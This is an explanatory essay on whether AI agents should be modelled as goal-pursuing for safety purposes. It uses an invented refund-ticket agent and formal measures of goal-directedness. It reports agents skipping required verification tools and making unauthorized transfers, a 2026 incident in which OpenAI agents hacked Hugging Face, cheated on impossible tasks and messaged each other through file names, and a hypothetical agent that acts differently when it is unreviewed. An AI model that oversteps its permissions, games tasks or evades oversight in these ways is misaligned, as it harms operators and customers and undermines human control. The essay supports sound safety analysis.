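# Whether an AI agent that behaves as if it has a goal must be modelled as an agent for safety purposes

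## Two ways to model a ticket-closing agent

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, a neural network that produces text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents book travel, write and run code, search company records and answer customers. Anyone who assesses the safety of such a system has to predict what it will do, sometimes in situations nobody has tried, and the prediction has to come from some description of the system. Two kinds are on offer. A rule model predicts the system's actions directly from its inputs, as a flow chart does, with no mention of a goal. An agent model predicts them from a goal that the system pursues and its beliefs about how to reach that goal. (The "agent" in "AI agent" is a trade name for a kind of product. It leaves open which description fits better.)

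The choice of model usually makes no difference, but it starts to matter when the ordinary way of doing a job fails. At that point some systems stop, while others show persistence, meaning they keep acting toward the outcome.

### A refund agent and its loop

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund tickets, the records that open when customers ask for their money back. The shop is invented, and the numbers throughout are illustrative. The operator has instructed the agent to settle each request under the shop's refund terms and then mark the ticket closed. The agent can call functions in other software, known as tools, to look up an order, ask the refund approval system for a decision, and pay a refund once it has an approval code. Other tools let it grant a goodwill credit of up to $50 without a code, write to the customer, pass the ticket to a member of staff, and mark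 the ticket closed.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. It sorts tools into three kinds that fit the shop well. Lookup tools only read. Verify tools also only read, but they act as a gate, like the approval system. Commit tools change something in the world, like the tools that make the payment, issue the credit and close the ticket.

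Companies now sell agents similar to the one in this example. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced new features for its customer-service agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

The underlying program is simple. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the part that all AI agents share as a loop that takes a user's input and has a language model produce either a tool call or a reply. For a refund ticket, the model reads the operator's instructions and the customer's message. It reasons, often by writing out some text, then names a tool and the details to send to it, such as an order number. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then rereads the whole text and picks the next step, until it produces a final reply instead of a tool call. A ticket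 might take six rounds. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, mentions that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls.

An error message enters this loop as more text for the model to read, just as a success does. Unless an engineer has written a special branch for failed tools, the model's policy, not the surrounding program, determines what happens next. A policy is the rule or probability distribution by which a system chooses an action in each situation. Training produces a language model's policy without anyone writing it down.

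### Four options when the approval system is down

Suppose a customer is owed $45, the order is in order, and the approval system returns an error. The agent has four options:

- retry, by calling the approval system again at once or after a wait;
- try another route, such as a backup approval service, the goodwill credit, or just marking the ticket closed;
- hand the ticket over to a person who can approve the refund;
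- stop and report, leaving the ticket open with a note that the refund has not gone out and why.

Using another route is not always a fault. If the shop set up a backup approval service for outages, the agent should use it. But the shop meant the goodwill credit for late parcels, and paying a refund through it skips the approval check. Such a payment is a workaround, an action that reaches the outcome by a route the operator did not intend or permit.

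Real agents also act when they should hold back. Liu and colleagues gave 17 language models 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differed in one detail, such as a broken tool or a contradictory record, so that acting was right in one and wrong in the other. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back correctly in only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. On the pairs with a failed tool, individual models got both tasks right in 25% to 76% of pairs. Some of the cases resemble the shop example. Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification tool by using a different one. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a verifier was missing but still made unauthorized $500 transfers.

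Stronger models have come out since, but they may still have this problem, because the models in this test that were better at finishing tasks were only slightly better at leaving them unfinished when they should. Ignorance explains only some of the failures. When the trouble surfaced during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already shown it. The benchmark also failed agents that stopped without saying anything. That standard is sensible for the shop too, since a customer whose ticket goes quiet is not much better off than one whose ticket is closed by mistake.

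None of this establishes that the models had goals. A trained habit of completing whatever is on the page could produce the same numbers.

### The same system under both models

Here is a rule model of the refund agent next to an agent model whose goal is "this ticket is marked closed".

| Situation | Rule model predicts | Agent model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval system approves | Pay the refund, close the ticket | Pay the refund, close the ticket |
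| Approval system refuses | Explain the refusal, close the ticket | Explain the refusal, close the ticket |
| Order number missing | Ask the customer for it | Ask the customer for it, since the ticket cannot close without it |
| Approval system down | Retry three times, then hand over to a person | Take whichever available route looks likeliest to get the ticket closed |

If the shop handles 10,000 tickets a month and the approval system is down for 40 of them, the two models make identical predictions on the other 9,960. An analyst who checks either model against the monthly log will find it at least 99.6% accurate but will learn nothing about which to trust in an outage. Only the 40 outage tickets could show which model is better, and a shop with a reliable approval system may have almost none of them.

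The last row also depends on which goal the analyst writes down. If the goal is "settled under the refund terms" instead of "marked closed", the agent model predicts a handover, as the rule model does. So an agent model does not always predict bad behaviour. The agent's beliefs matter as much as its goal. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a pizza drone with a perfectly friendly goal and a map that labels a highway as the delivery address. The refund agent could likewise pursue the right outcome but mistakenly believe that the goodwill credit is an approved substitute.

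After one workaround, a defender of the rule model can reasonably add the line "if approval is down, grant a credit". But the shop might then turn off the credit, and the agent might mark the ticket closed unpaid and, once that option is gone too, reuse an approval code from an old ticket. The rule model needs another line for each surprise, while a single goal explains them all. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes this point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* about an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A purely mechanical account would miss what those behaviours have in common, which is the goal. Weighing a longer list of rules against a goal takes some mathematics, and one workaround is not enough evidence to do it.

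### Physical, design and intentional stances

The idea of predicting a machine's behaviour by treating it as if it had a goal is older than language models. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances, in *Intentional Systems* (1971).

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of nature. For example, Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, as *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out.

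Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails when the clock breaks, and the predictor then has to use the physical stance.

The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the procedure Dennett (1981) gives in *True Believers*, the analyst works out what the system ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will do what furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. For the refund agent in an outage, an analyst might suppose that it believes the approval system is down and the credit tool works, and that it wants the ticket closed. The analyst would then predict that it will issue a $45 credit.

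Dennett's main example was the chess computer. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for their own designers to predict from the design. An opponent could predict better by working out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the position, and expecting the program to play it. This could fail because the program might play badly or the opponent might not find the best move. The choice of stance was practical, and the same person could take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when reprogramming it and the physical stance when repairing it. Likewise, a technician who finds that the shop's server has lost power doesn't need to consider the agent's goals.

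A thermostat can be described by a rule or by a goal. The rule is to close the switch when the room is colder than the setting. In Bennett's intentional description, the thermostat perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it at 65, and thinks that closing the switch will raise the temperature. Orseau and colleagues, who call a system under a rule model a "device", consider the thermostat a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

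The two descriptions of the thermostat make different predictions if its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of the heater, as Levine imagines. Whenever the room gets colder, the thermostat closes the switch, which cools the room further. The rule predicts this perfectly, but the goal "keep the room at 65" predicts the opposite. We could keep the goal by adding an unshakeable belief that closing the switch brings heat, but this just restates the rule. The rule is therefore the better description of the thermostat. As with the refund agent, both descriptions fit in ordinary conditions, and only a disturbance tells them apart.

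A goal model can suit a system better than a rule model even when the system's machinery is simple and reactive. Orseau and colleagues give the example of one component of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The component can play at a high level without searching through future moves, using only a fixed mapping from board to move. Describing it as a mechanism takes an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. A language model is also an enormous list of numbers, so the absence of a visible planner inside it does not settle which kind of model suits it better.

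The intentional stance is easy to abuse, as Dennett himself pointed out. A lectern behaves just as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wished to stay there. This attribution is worthless, because everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to match. An analyst who reads the log of an outage and then announces that the agent wanted whatever it ended up doing makes the same mistake. To avoid it, the analyst has to write down the agent's supposed goal before the outage.

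### What is possible and what is likely

For a safety analysis, a model of the refund agent must show which harmful actions the agent could take and which it probably will take.

An agent's tools and permissions mostly determine what it can do. When approval is down, the agent can still grant credits, close tickets with nothing paid, and tell customers that money is on its way when it isn't. An analyst can list these actions without considering goals. The strongest protections also often work by limiting what the agent can do. In Liu and colleagues' tests, three models attempted bank transfers of $5,000,000, and only a lack of funds in the simulated account stopped them. The lack of funds would have worked equally well against a goal-pursuer, a rule-follower or a program with a bug.

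Predicting what the agent is likely to do is harder, and assuming it has a goal can help a lot. Dennett notes that a player in a typical chess position has a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Someone who can't predict the exact move can still rule out most of the others. Similarly, only a few of the actions the refund agent could take in an outage end with a closed ticket, and those should be tested first and monitored most closely. However, this method assumes that the system is reasonably good at achieving its goal, so it misses plain blunders, which can empty an account just as thoroughly as planned actions.

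### Three meanings of "must"

People can mean different things when they say that an AI agent must be modelled as an agent, and they often misunderstand each other.

Some people who say a system must be modelled as an agent mean that it is one, so a description without goals would leave out a fact about it. Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in abundance, so once prediction succeeds there is little more to find out. Other philosophers require more than successful prediction. A safety analysis can proceed without settling this dispute by using an as-if goal, which the analyst attributes to the system because it predicts behaviour, without making any claim about feeling or inner experience.

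Others mean that nothing else predicts the system as well. To test this claim, we need a named rival model and a stated range of situations. A thermostat fails the test, while a chess computer passes it for its opponent. Levine thinks that AI agents increasingly belong with the chess computer. Levine argues that the old objection that software cannot have goals holds for calculators and compilers, but when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. This is weak evidence that the answer predicts anything, since people ask the same question about printers.

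The last meaning is about cost. An analyst may doubt that the refund agent has the goal of closing tickets and still be unable to ignore the possibility. Suppose that an agent with this goal would waste a $50 credit on each of the 40 outage tickets every month, a loss of $24,000 a year. Turning the credit tool off during outages would prevent this and cost $600 a year in staff time. The precaution is worth taking if the probability that the agent model is right exceeds 600/24,000, or 2.5%. An analyst who puts it at 5% should therefore turn the tool off during outages, despite believing that the agent probably has no such goal. The chess computer is the reverse case. Its opponent can hardly predict its moves without assuming it has a goal, but losing at chess is not a safety problem.

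## What it takes to say that a system has a goal

Suppose that during an outage the refund agent issues a $45 goodwill credit and closes the ticket. An engineer reads the log and says that the agent wanted the ticket closed. A colleague objects that software doesn't want anything. The two could still agree on everything the agent will do next, because the engineer's claim is ambiguous. It might mean only that assuming the goal helps predict what the agent does. It might instead mean that something inside the agent represents a closed ticket and guides its choices, or even that the agent has purposes in the way that people do. The log is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

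### Prediction as the whole story

On Dennett's view, the engineer needs only the first claim, because to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes a later version of the criterion, which covers anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". The word "voluminously" excludes the lectern, because attributing to it a desire to stay put yields only one prediction.

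This seems to make belief a matter of the predictor's convenience, but Dennett argued that the intentional stance picks out patterns that exist whether or not anyone finds them convenient. He imagined Martians who don't need the stance because they can predict people by computing the motion of every particle in their bodies. He thought they would still miss these patterns if they never took it. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, the Martians can foresee each movement of the fingers and vocal cords, but they might not notice that countless other movements, or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, an analyst who only counts the refund agent's tool calls could miss that several different ones all end with a closed ticket.

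Dennett thought it natural to look for inner states that explain why the intentional stance works on a system. But on his view, those states are not part of what makes it true that the system has a goal.

List notes that many people will find this too dependent on the interpreter. List's own test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. For free will, List also requires that the system's beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. This is stronger, because a goal might summarise a system's behaviour well without causing any of it.

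### One system, many goals

A group of researchers on "as-if agency" uses Dennett's method without adopting his thesis. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and stay neutral on whether a true agent needs something more. They regard the stance as optional, and think an observer who takes it can usually choose among several goals to attribute to the system.

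Their mathematics starts with an observer who knows a system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer then makes up an environment and an event in it that counts as success. If no other policy would make success more likely in that environment, the observer may treat the system as believing it is there and trying to bring the event about. The environment does not have to resemble the real one, since beliefs can be false. For example, granting the credit could be optimal in a world where credits are an approved substitute and success means settling the ticket under the refund terms, or in a world where the terms forbid such credits and success means a closed ticket. The same action can therefore be described as an honest mistake or as disregard for the rules.

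McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. If the system succeeds whatever it does, every policy is optimal, including a rock's, so we learn nothing about a rock by interpreting it this way.

Another result is that a policy can be the only optimal one for some goal if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. Suppose a system sometimes retries and sometimes hands over in the same situation, and that this mixture is optimal. Then always retrying would do just as well, so the mixture is not the only optimal policy. Conversely, for any deterministic system, the observer can invent an environment in which every departure from the system's actual behaviour lowers the chance of success. But as with the lectern, the "goal" is just to do whatever the system does, and the observer had to know the behaviour first to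 write the goal down.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the same researchers question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. A safety analyst can live with that. Comparing one goal with one rival model of one system doesn't require sorting the world's systems into two bins. (There are also mathematical limits on how far behaviour can narrow down the goal.)

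The beliefs attributed to a system along with an as-if goal may not match what its information supports. In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, the system tries to make success happen at least once and may not know whether it already has. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment and the payment tool times out. Nine times out of ten, such a payment has gone through. If the goal is that the customer gets paid at least once, the best action is to pay again, because a second payment helps if the first failed and does no harm to that goal if it went through. An observer can therefore always describe the agent as if it had ruled out having succeeded already, even where success is likely. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating "value-laden filtering". A double refund may result from a goal that left out "and only once", even if the agent's information was fine, so an engineer who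 concludes that the agent thought the first payment had failed may be looking for the fault in the wrong place.

### Block's look-up table

Critics of Dennett usually argue that having a goal requires inner representations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for instance, held that wanting something means having a sentence-like representation of it in the head that helps cause one's behaviour. The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

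Block imagines programmers who write out every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that line and sends back the next one. After each further reply, it finds a conversation that starts with everything typed so far and again sends back the next line. It can talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but it only looks things up, and Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. He credited any intelligence in its answers to the programmers. If Block is right, two systems can behave identically although only one of them has a mind, so there must be more to having beliefs than successful prediction.

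Nobody could build this machine, because its table would have to hold more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because his argument concerns what intelligence is, not which machines we can build. A follower of Dennett can reply that the size of the table matters a great deal in practice. If no real system could hold a table that large, then a real system that behaves this well must use a more sophisticated process than looking up answers, and its behaviour is good evidence of that process.

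The reply is weaker for systems with narrow jobs. Suppose each round of a refund ticket can bring any of 20 different inputs. There are then 20⁶, or 64 million, possible tickets of six rounds. A lookup table covering them would fit on a cheap disk, so an agent's success on short tickets does little to rule out a table. For thirty rounds there are about 10³⁹ possible tickets, which is more than any table could hold, so success on long and varied tickets rules one out almost entirely.

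*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) defines what a machine's internal states must be like for it to count as having a goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters.) The test is whether an observer can map each internal state to a set of beliefs so that two conditions hold, rather than whether the intentional stance predicts better than physics. The beliefs must change with each new input according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on evidence, and the machine must take the actions that are best for its goal given those beliefs. For the refund agent, the state that follows an error message would have to correspond to a higher probability that the approval system is down, and its next action would have to make sense given that probability.

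The beliefs need only be consistent, and they can be wrong about the world. But the definition is too strict for a real language model, because it allows no approximate reasoning. It is also looser than Block would like. A table that stores the best action for every history would satisfy the definition, since an observer can map each history to the beliefs it supports. So the definition does not capture whatever Block's machine lacks.

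Other critics require more than representations. *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that wants are physical things or events, so pure logic alone cannot produce them. A purely logical machine would therefore never want anything, and its behaviour would not be goal-directed. On this account, real goal-directed systems share a nested physical structure. Someone who believes AI systems can have wants could point out that a running program is also a physical process. The question would then be whether it has the right structure.

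The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) draws a different distinction in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*. He argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that so far people have imposed those purposes on them, while living things have purposes of their own. Shea thinks this difference matters for the ethics and welfare of AI. Lacking such purposes does not make an AI system safe, because in his view AI systems lack them even when they start to pursue goals that conflict with ours.

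### Whether behaviour is enough for safety

Most people who work on safety would like to skip the question of what it takes to have a goal, and they have a good argument for doing so. Harm comes from what a system does. If the refund agent wastes a $50 credit on each of 40 outage tickets, the shop loses $2,000 whether the agent has a rich inner life, a set of representations or a large lookup table. The shop therefore needs only an as-if goal that correctly predicts the credits. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) bases a legal proposal on similar grounds, treating AI systems as pursuing goals for purely pragmatic reasons without assuming that they are conscious.

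The argument is sound if "what a system does" means its whole policy. Two systems with the same policy would act alike in every situation, including those that never arise, so they would be equally dangerous. Block's machine, given a long enough table and access to a bank account, would be as dangerous as the person it imitated.

But nobody has the whole policy. McGregor and colleagues assume that their observer knows it, or at least has a model of it, whereas the shop has only a log. Two systems with different policies can produce identical logs.

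Suppose the shop compares two versions of its agent in a one-month trial. Each version receives 40 outage tickets and hands all 40 to a member of staff. In the first version, the state that determines whether to hand over a ticket tracks whether the refund has an approval code. In the second, it tracks whether a supervisor is reviewing the ticket, which is true of every ticket in the trial. The goal "settle tickets under the refund terms" fits both records perfectly. When the shop later stops the reviews, the first version keeps handing tickets over, but the second begins to issue credits. The as-if goal therefore described the second version's behaviour well during the trial but predicted it badly afterwards.

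The look-up table fails differently. If it covers six rounds, it matches a goal-pursuing agent on every ticket of six rounds or fewer. On the seventh round it has no entry, so the machine stops or does something arbitrary, while the goal-pursuing agent keeps working toward its goal.

So the safety argument holds for actions of the kind observed, in situations like those observed. Outside that range, the system's internals matter whether or not it has a mind, because what it represents and how it uses those representations are evidence about the unobserved parts of its policy. Biehl and Virgo make the related point that whether a machine has a consistent interpretation depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings. A correct account of the second version's internals would still have applied in the month without reviews, whereas the log did not.

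A trial with some unreviewed tickets would also have exposed the second version, and it would have taken much less work than looking inside the system. But someone would have had to think of varying whether tickets were reviewed, and the agent would have had to be unable to tell that anyone would read the results. Looking inside is also difficult. Biehl and Virgo assume that we know what happens inside a system at the physical level, and they admit that this is a strong assumption.

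### Anthropomorphism and a thin sense of "want"

Another objection is that words like "goal" and "want" mislead people, however carefully an analyst defines them. This objection became prominent after July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three bot "civilizations", and that critics accused Patel of building castles in the sky. The National's editorial *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) instead described the hack as systems behaving exactly as people had designed them to.

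There is good evidence that people see minds too easily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review much of it in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. In an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users credited the simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding and empathy. People may have evolved to see agents everywhere because mistaking a bush for a predator does little harm, while the opposite mistake can be fatal. Language models strengthen this tendency, because until recently people wrote almost all fluent prose. Freire and colleagues warn that even experts slip into the language of beliefs and goals, and so assume the agency that is in dispute.

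Turning off the credit tool is an easy precaution, and it can be right to take it on a 5% chance that the agent pursues closed tickets, just as it can be right to run from a rustling bush. It is a mistake to later count the precaution as evidence that the agent has that goal, or that there was a predator in the bush.

One reply to the objection is to define wanting by behaviour rather than feelings. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants, which he then thought unclear. He later defined an AI's wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from its training. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, quotes this definition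 and compares it with saying that a cat wants to come in, which we can tell from its scratching at the door without any theory of what it feels.

This answers the objection that the word implies consciousness. It also answers the editorial, because a system can behave as designed and still have aims in this sense, as a chess program does when it gives up its queen to force checkmate. Someone who knew only that OpenAI's agents would behave as designed could not have predicted that they would break into another company.

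The definition depends heavily on what "reasonable" means, though. It might be reasonable to say that a thermostat aims at 65 degrees, but someone determined enough could attribute aims even to a lectern. One way to tighten the definition is to call an aim reasonable when, stated in advance, it predicts the system's behaviour better than a stated rule does. A test could then refute the claim that a system has a particular aim.

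A thin definition also proves less than a thick one. Cheung sets out Gowers's argument about extinction as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W stands for an AI having any wants at all, K for our deaths being among those wants, and A for the AI having the means to kill us. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%". That is easy to accept under his definition, but the definition also makes W true of an AI that does nothing except close tickets, so knowing that W is true helps very little in estimating K. A reader who accepts W in this thin sense and then estimates K by picturing an AI with ambitions and grudges is using two different senses of "want". The same mistake is easy to make with the refund agent. There may be good evidence that it wants the ticket closed, but the claim that it wants to get around the approval system needs separate evidence.

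### Where a person would stop

Defining "goal" does not remove every human assumption from predictions about a system. Cheung distinguishes a weak form of anthropomorphism, which treats a system as human-like in order to predict it, from a strong form, which treats it as human in every respect. Someone making a typical error of the strong form would reason that a machine won't go to great lengths for a stupid test because no person would.

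The Hugging Face agents did go to such lengths. According to Cheung, whose account follows an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. A human contestant given an impossible task would probably have complained to the organisers and stopped working on it, but the agents' training had made them very persistent, and they kept looking for ways to cheat. One of them noticed that it could send messages to others through the names of files in a shared cache. This grew into a message board that about 1,200 agents joined.

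People stop because they want other things as well. A clerk who finds the approval system down at ten to five wants to go home, doesn't want to be fired, and would feel foolish forging an approval code over $45. When we say that the clerk wants to close the ticket, we don't mention these other motives because listeners assume them. If an analyst says the same of the refund agent, listeners will assume similar motives, and they may be wrong. The agent may have learned some similar restraint in training, but the as-if goal "this ticket is marked closed" doesn't include it.

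An analyst can also overestimate how persistent an agent is. An agent that keeps no record between sessions would not return on Tuesday to a ticket left waiting on Monday, as a clerk would, however persistent it had been on Monday. An analyst who attributes a goal to the agent should therefore record separately what is supposed to make it stop, such as a limit on tool calls, a missing permission or a trained habit of handing over, and the evidence that each one works.

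## Scoring a goal against a set of rules

A defender of the rule model can add a line for every new workaround, so no log can refute it outright. But a rule model that can be extended to fit any log has to spread its probability over all of them, which leaves very little for the one that occurred. A goal that picks out one action in each situation concentrates its probability on a few logs. If one of those occurs, the goal will have given it a much higher probability than the rule model did.

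Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. It takes a log, a list of candidate goals and a class of possible rules, and returns the probability that the agent model is the better description.

### The two averages

The calculation compares two hypotheses, each made up of many specific ones. On one side are all the rule tables that the system might be following, and on the other all the goals it might be pursuing. Each table and each goal assigns some probability to the actions in the log, given the inputs the system received. Averaging over the rule tables gives a number R, and averaging over the goals gives a number G. Orseau and colleagues start with a probability of one half on each side and assume that nothing else could have produced the log. Bayes' theorem then gives

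P(agent model | log) = G / (G + R)

The ratio G/R, which statisticians call a Bayes factor, is the odds in favour of the agent model when the two sides start equal.

To compute G, the analyst works out which action would best serve each goal at every step. The method doesn't require a perfect pursuer. It supposes that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. Since nobody knows the error rate ε, the method averages over every value from 0 to 1, treating all as equally likely. If there are four possible actions and exactly one of them serves the goal at each step, the probability of the log under that goal is

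1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/3)^(T − k)

Here T is the number of steps, k is the number of steps at which the system took the goal-serving action, and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. G is the average of this quantity over the candidate goals.

To compute R, Orseau and colleagues use tables that give a probability for each action in each situation. They assume that every set of probabilities is equally likely at the start, and that behaviour in one situation carries no information about behaviour in another. So when a situation first comes up, each of the four actions has a probability of 1/4. If the system takes the same action each time the situation recurs, the probability of that action rises to 2/5 the second time, 3/6 the third and 4/7 the fourth.

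### A log with ten obstacles

Suppose the refund agent meets ten different obstacles in a test, including the approval outage and a closing form that rejects a blank "reason" field. At each obstacle the agent can grant a credit, reuse an old approval code, invent an entry for a record, or hand over to staff. Only one of these actions closes the ticket, and it varies by obstacle. Granting a credit works during the outage, and inventing a reason works for the form. Before the test, the analyst wrote down four candidate goals: "this ticket is marked closed", "settled under the refund terms", "as little money spent as possible" and "as few steps as possible". The test and its results are illustrative.

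If the agent takes the ticket-closing action all ten times, the goal of closing tickets gives the log a probability of 1/11, which is the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ over all error rates. If the other three goals never favour the action taken, each gives the log a probability of about 1 in 650,000, which is small enough to ignore. Averaging over the four goals gives G = 1/44. Every obstacle is new to the rule tables, so R is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The odds are roughly 24,000 to 1 for the agent model.

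Now suppose the agent meets the approval outage ten times and grants a credit each time. G is still 0.0227. But the rule tables adapt, and R is the product 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, which comes to 1/286, or 0.0035. The odds fall to 6.5 to 1.

| Illustrative log | Agent model (G) | Rule model (R) | Odds for the agent model | Probability of the agent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different obstacles, closing action every time | 0.0227 | 0.00000095 | about 24,000 to 1 | 99.996% |
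| One obstacle met ten times, closing action every time | 0.0227 | 0.0035 | 6.5 to 1 | 87% |
| Ten different obstacles, closing action eight times | 0.000056 | 0.00000095 | about 59 to 1 | 98% |

In the last row the agent misses twice, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 400, though they still clearly favour the goal. The formula counts both misses as errors whatever their cause, so an agent that handed over two tickets out of restraint gets the same score as one that tried to close them and failed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about behavioural measures in general, since a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

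Under these formulas, a single workaround leaves the odds even, because G and R are both exactly 1/4 after one obstacle. The odds rise to 1.8 to 1 after two different obstacles, 4.4 to 1 after three and 43 to 1 after five.

### Why repeats count for so little

Even 6.5 to 1 overstates the evidence for the goal in the repeated outage. The rule "if approval is down, grant a credit" predicts those ten tickets just as well as the goal does, so the tickets should not favour either. The 6.5 arises because the two sides make different assumptions about errors. The goals come with one favoured action and one error rate, whereas the rule tables initially allow any mix of the four actions, and their predictions improve only as tickets show that the system nearly always does the same thing. The goal's advantage grows with repetition, and at 40 outage tickets, a month's worth for the shop, the same formulas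 give 75 to 1.

We can correct this by giving the rules the same form as the goals, with one favoured action for each obstacle and the same uncertainty about the error rate. If a single obstacle repeats, the odds are then exactly even, whether it comes up ten times or ten thousand. With ten different obstacles, they are still about 24,000 to 1 in favour of the goal. The evidence for the goal therefore comes from the variety of obstacles, and closing more tickets adds none by itself.

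The obstacles must also require different workarounds. If the agent closed the ticket with the same tool at all ten, the single rule "when blocked, use that tool" would describe the whole log, so the ten would count as one obstacle for this purpose. A good test therefore includes obstacles where the earlier workaround fails and the agent can close the ticket only by doing something else.

### Results in a small grid

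Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. The rules could depend only on what was in front of the triangle and on its last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations, and more than 10¹⁴ possible tables that assign each situation a fixed response.

The results mostly match intuition. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the rules by hundreds of millions to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the goal by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, they favoured the goal by nearly 100,000 to 1. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient trip there was stronger evidence of a goal than a direct trip to an easy target.

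Two of the other results call for caution. In one, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave the rule model a probability of 92%, although neither model described the behaviour well. Blind guessing, with a probability of 1/4 for every move, would have fitted the log about 20 times as well as the rules did. But guessing wasn't included as a separate model, and the method has to divide all its probability between the two models it is given. An analyst should also compute the score for blind guessing, and distrust both models if neither beats it.

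In the other, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away toward another. The odds favoured the rules over a model with a single fixed goal by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed a small probability of the goal changing at each step, the odds favoured the agent model by hundreds of trillions to 1. The refund agent could behave similarly if it tried to close a ticket until a member of staff replied and then followed the refund terms. An analyst who had allowed only for fixed goals might conclude that the agent had no goal.

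A grid like this is very different from a language model with tools. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. The shop can still use the arithmetic, because a person can sort the agent's tool calls into a few actions and judge which would close the ticket. However, how the person sorts them is a modelling choice that affects the answer.

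### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The Bayes factor shows which of two models fits better. An analyst may also want to know how strongly a particular goal shapes what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It defines a choice as goal-directed, with respect to some goal, to the extent that we can predict the choice well by supposing that it optimises for that goal. The goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is.

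To turn this definition into a score, they need to know what a less than perfect pursuer of the goal would do. For each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most of it avoids building in assumptions about how the system makes mistakes.) This gives a family of policies that runs from perfect pursuit through pure chance to perfect avoidance. The score uses whichever member of the family best predicts the system's actual choices, and measures how much better it does than blind guessing. For a single choice among n options,

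MEG = max over q of E[ log q(action | situation) − log(1/n) ]

where q ranges over the family and E is the average over what the system really does. For a series of choices, the terms are added up. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

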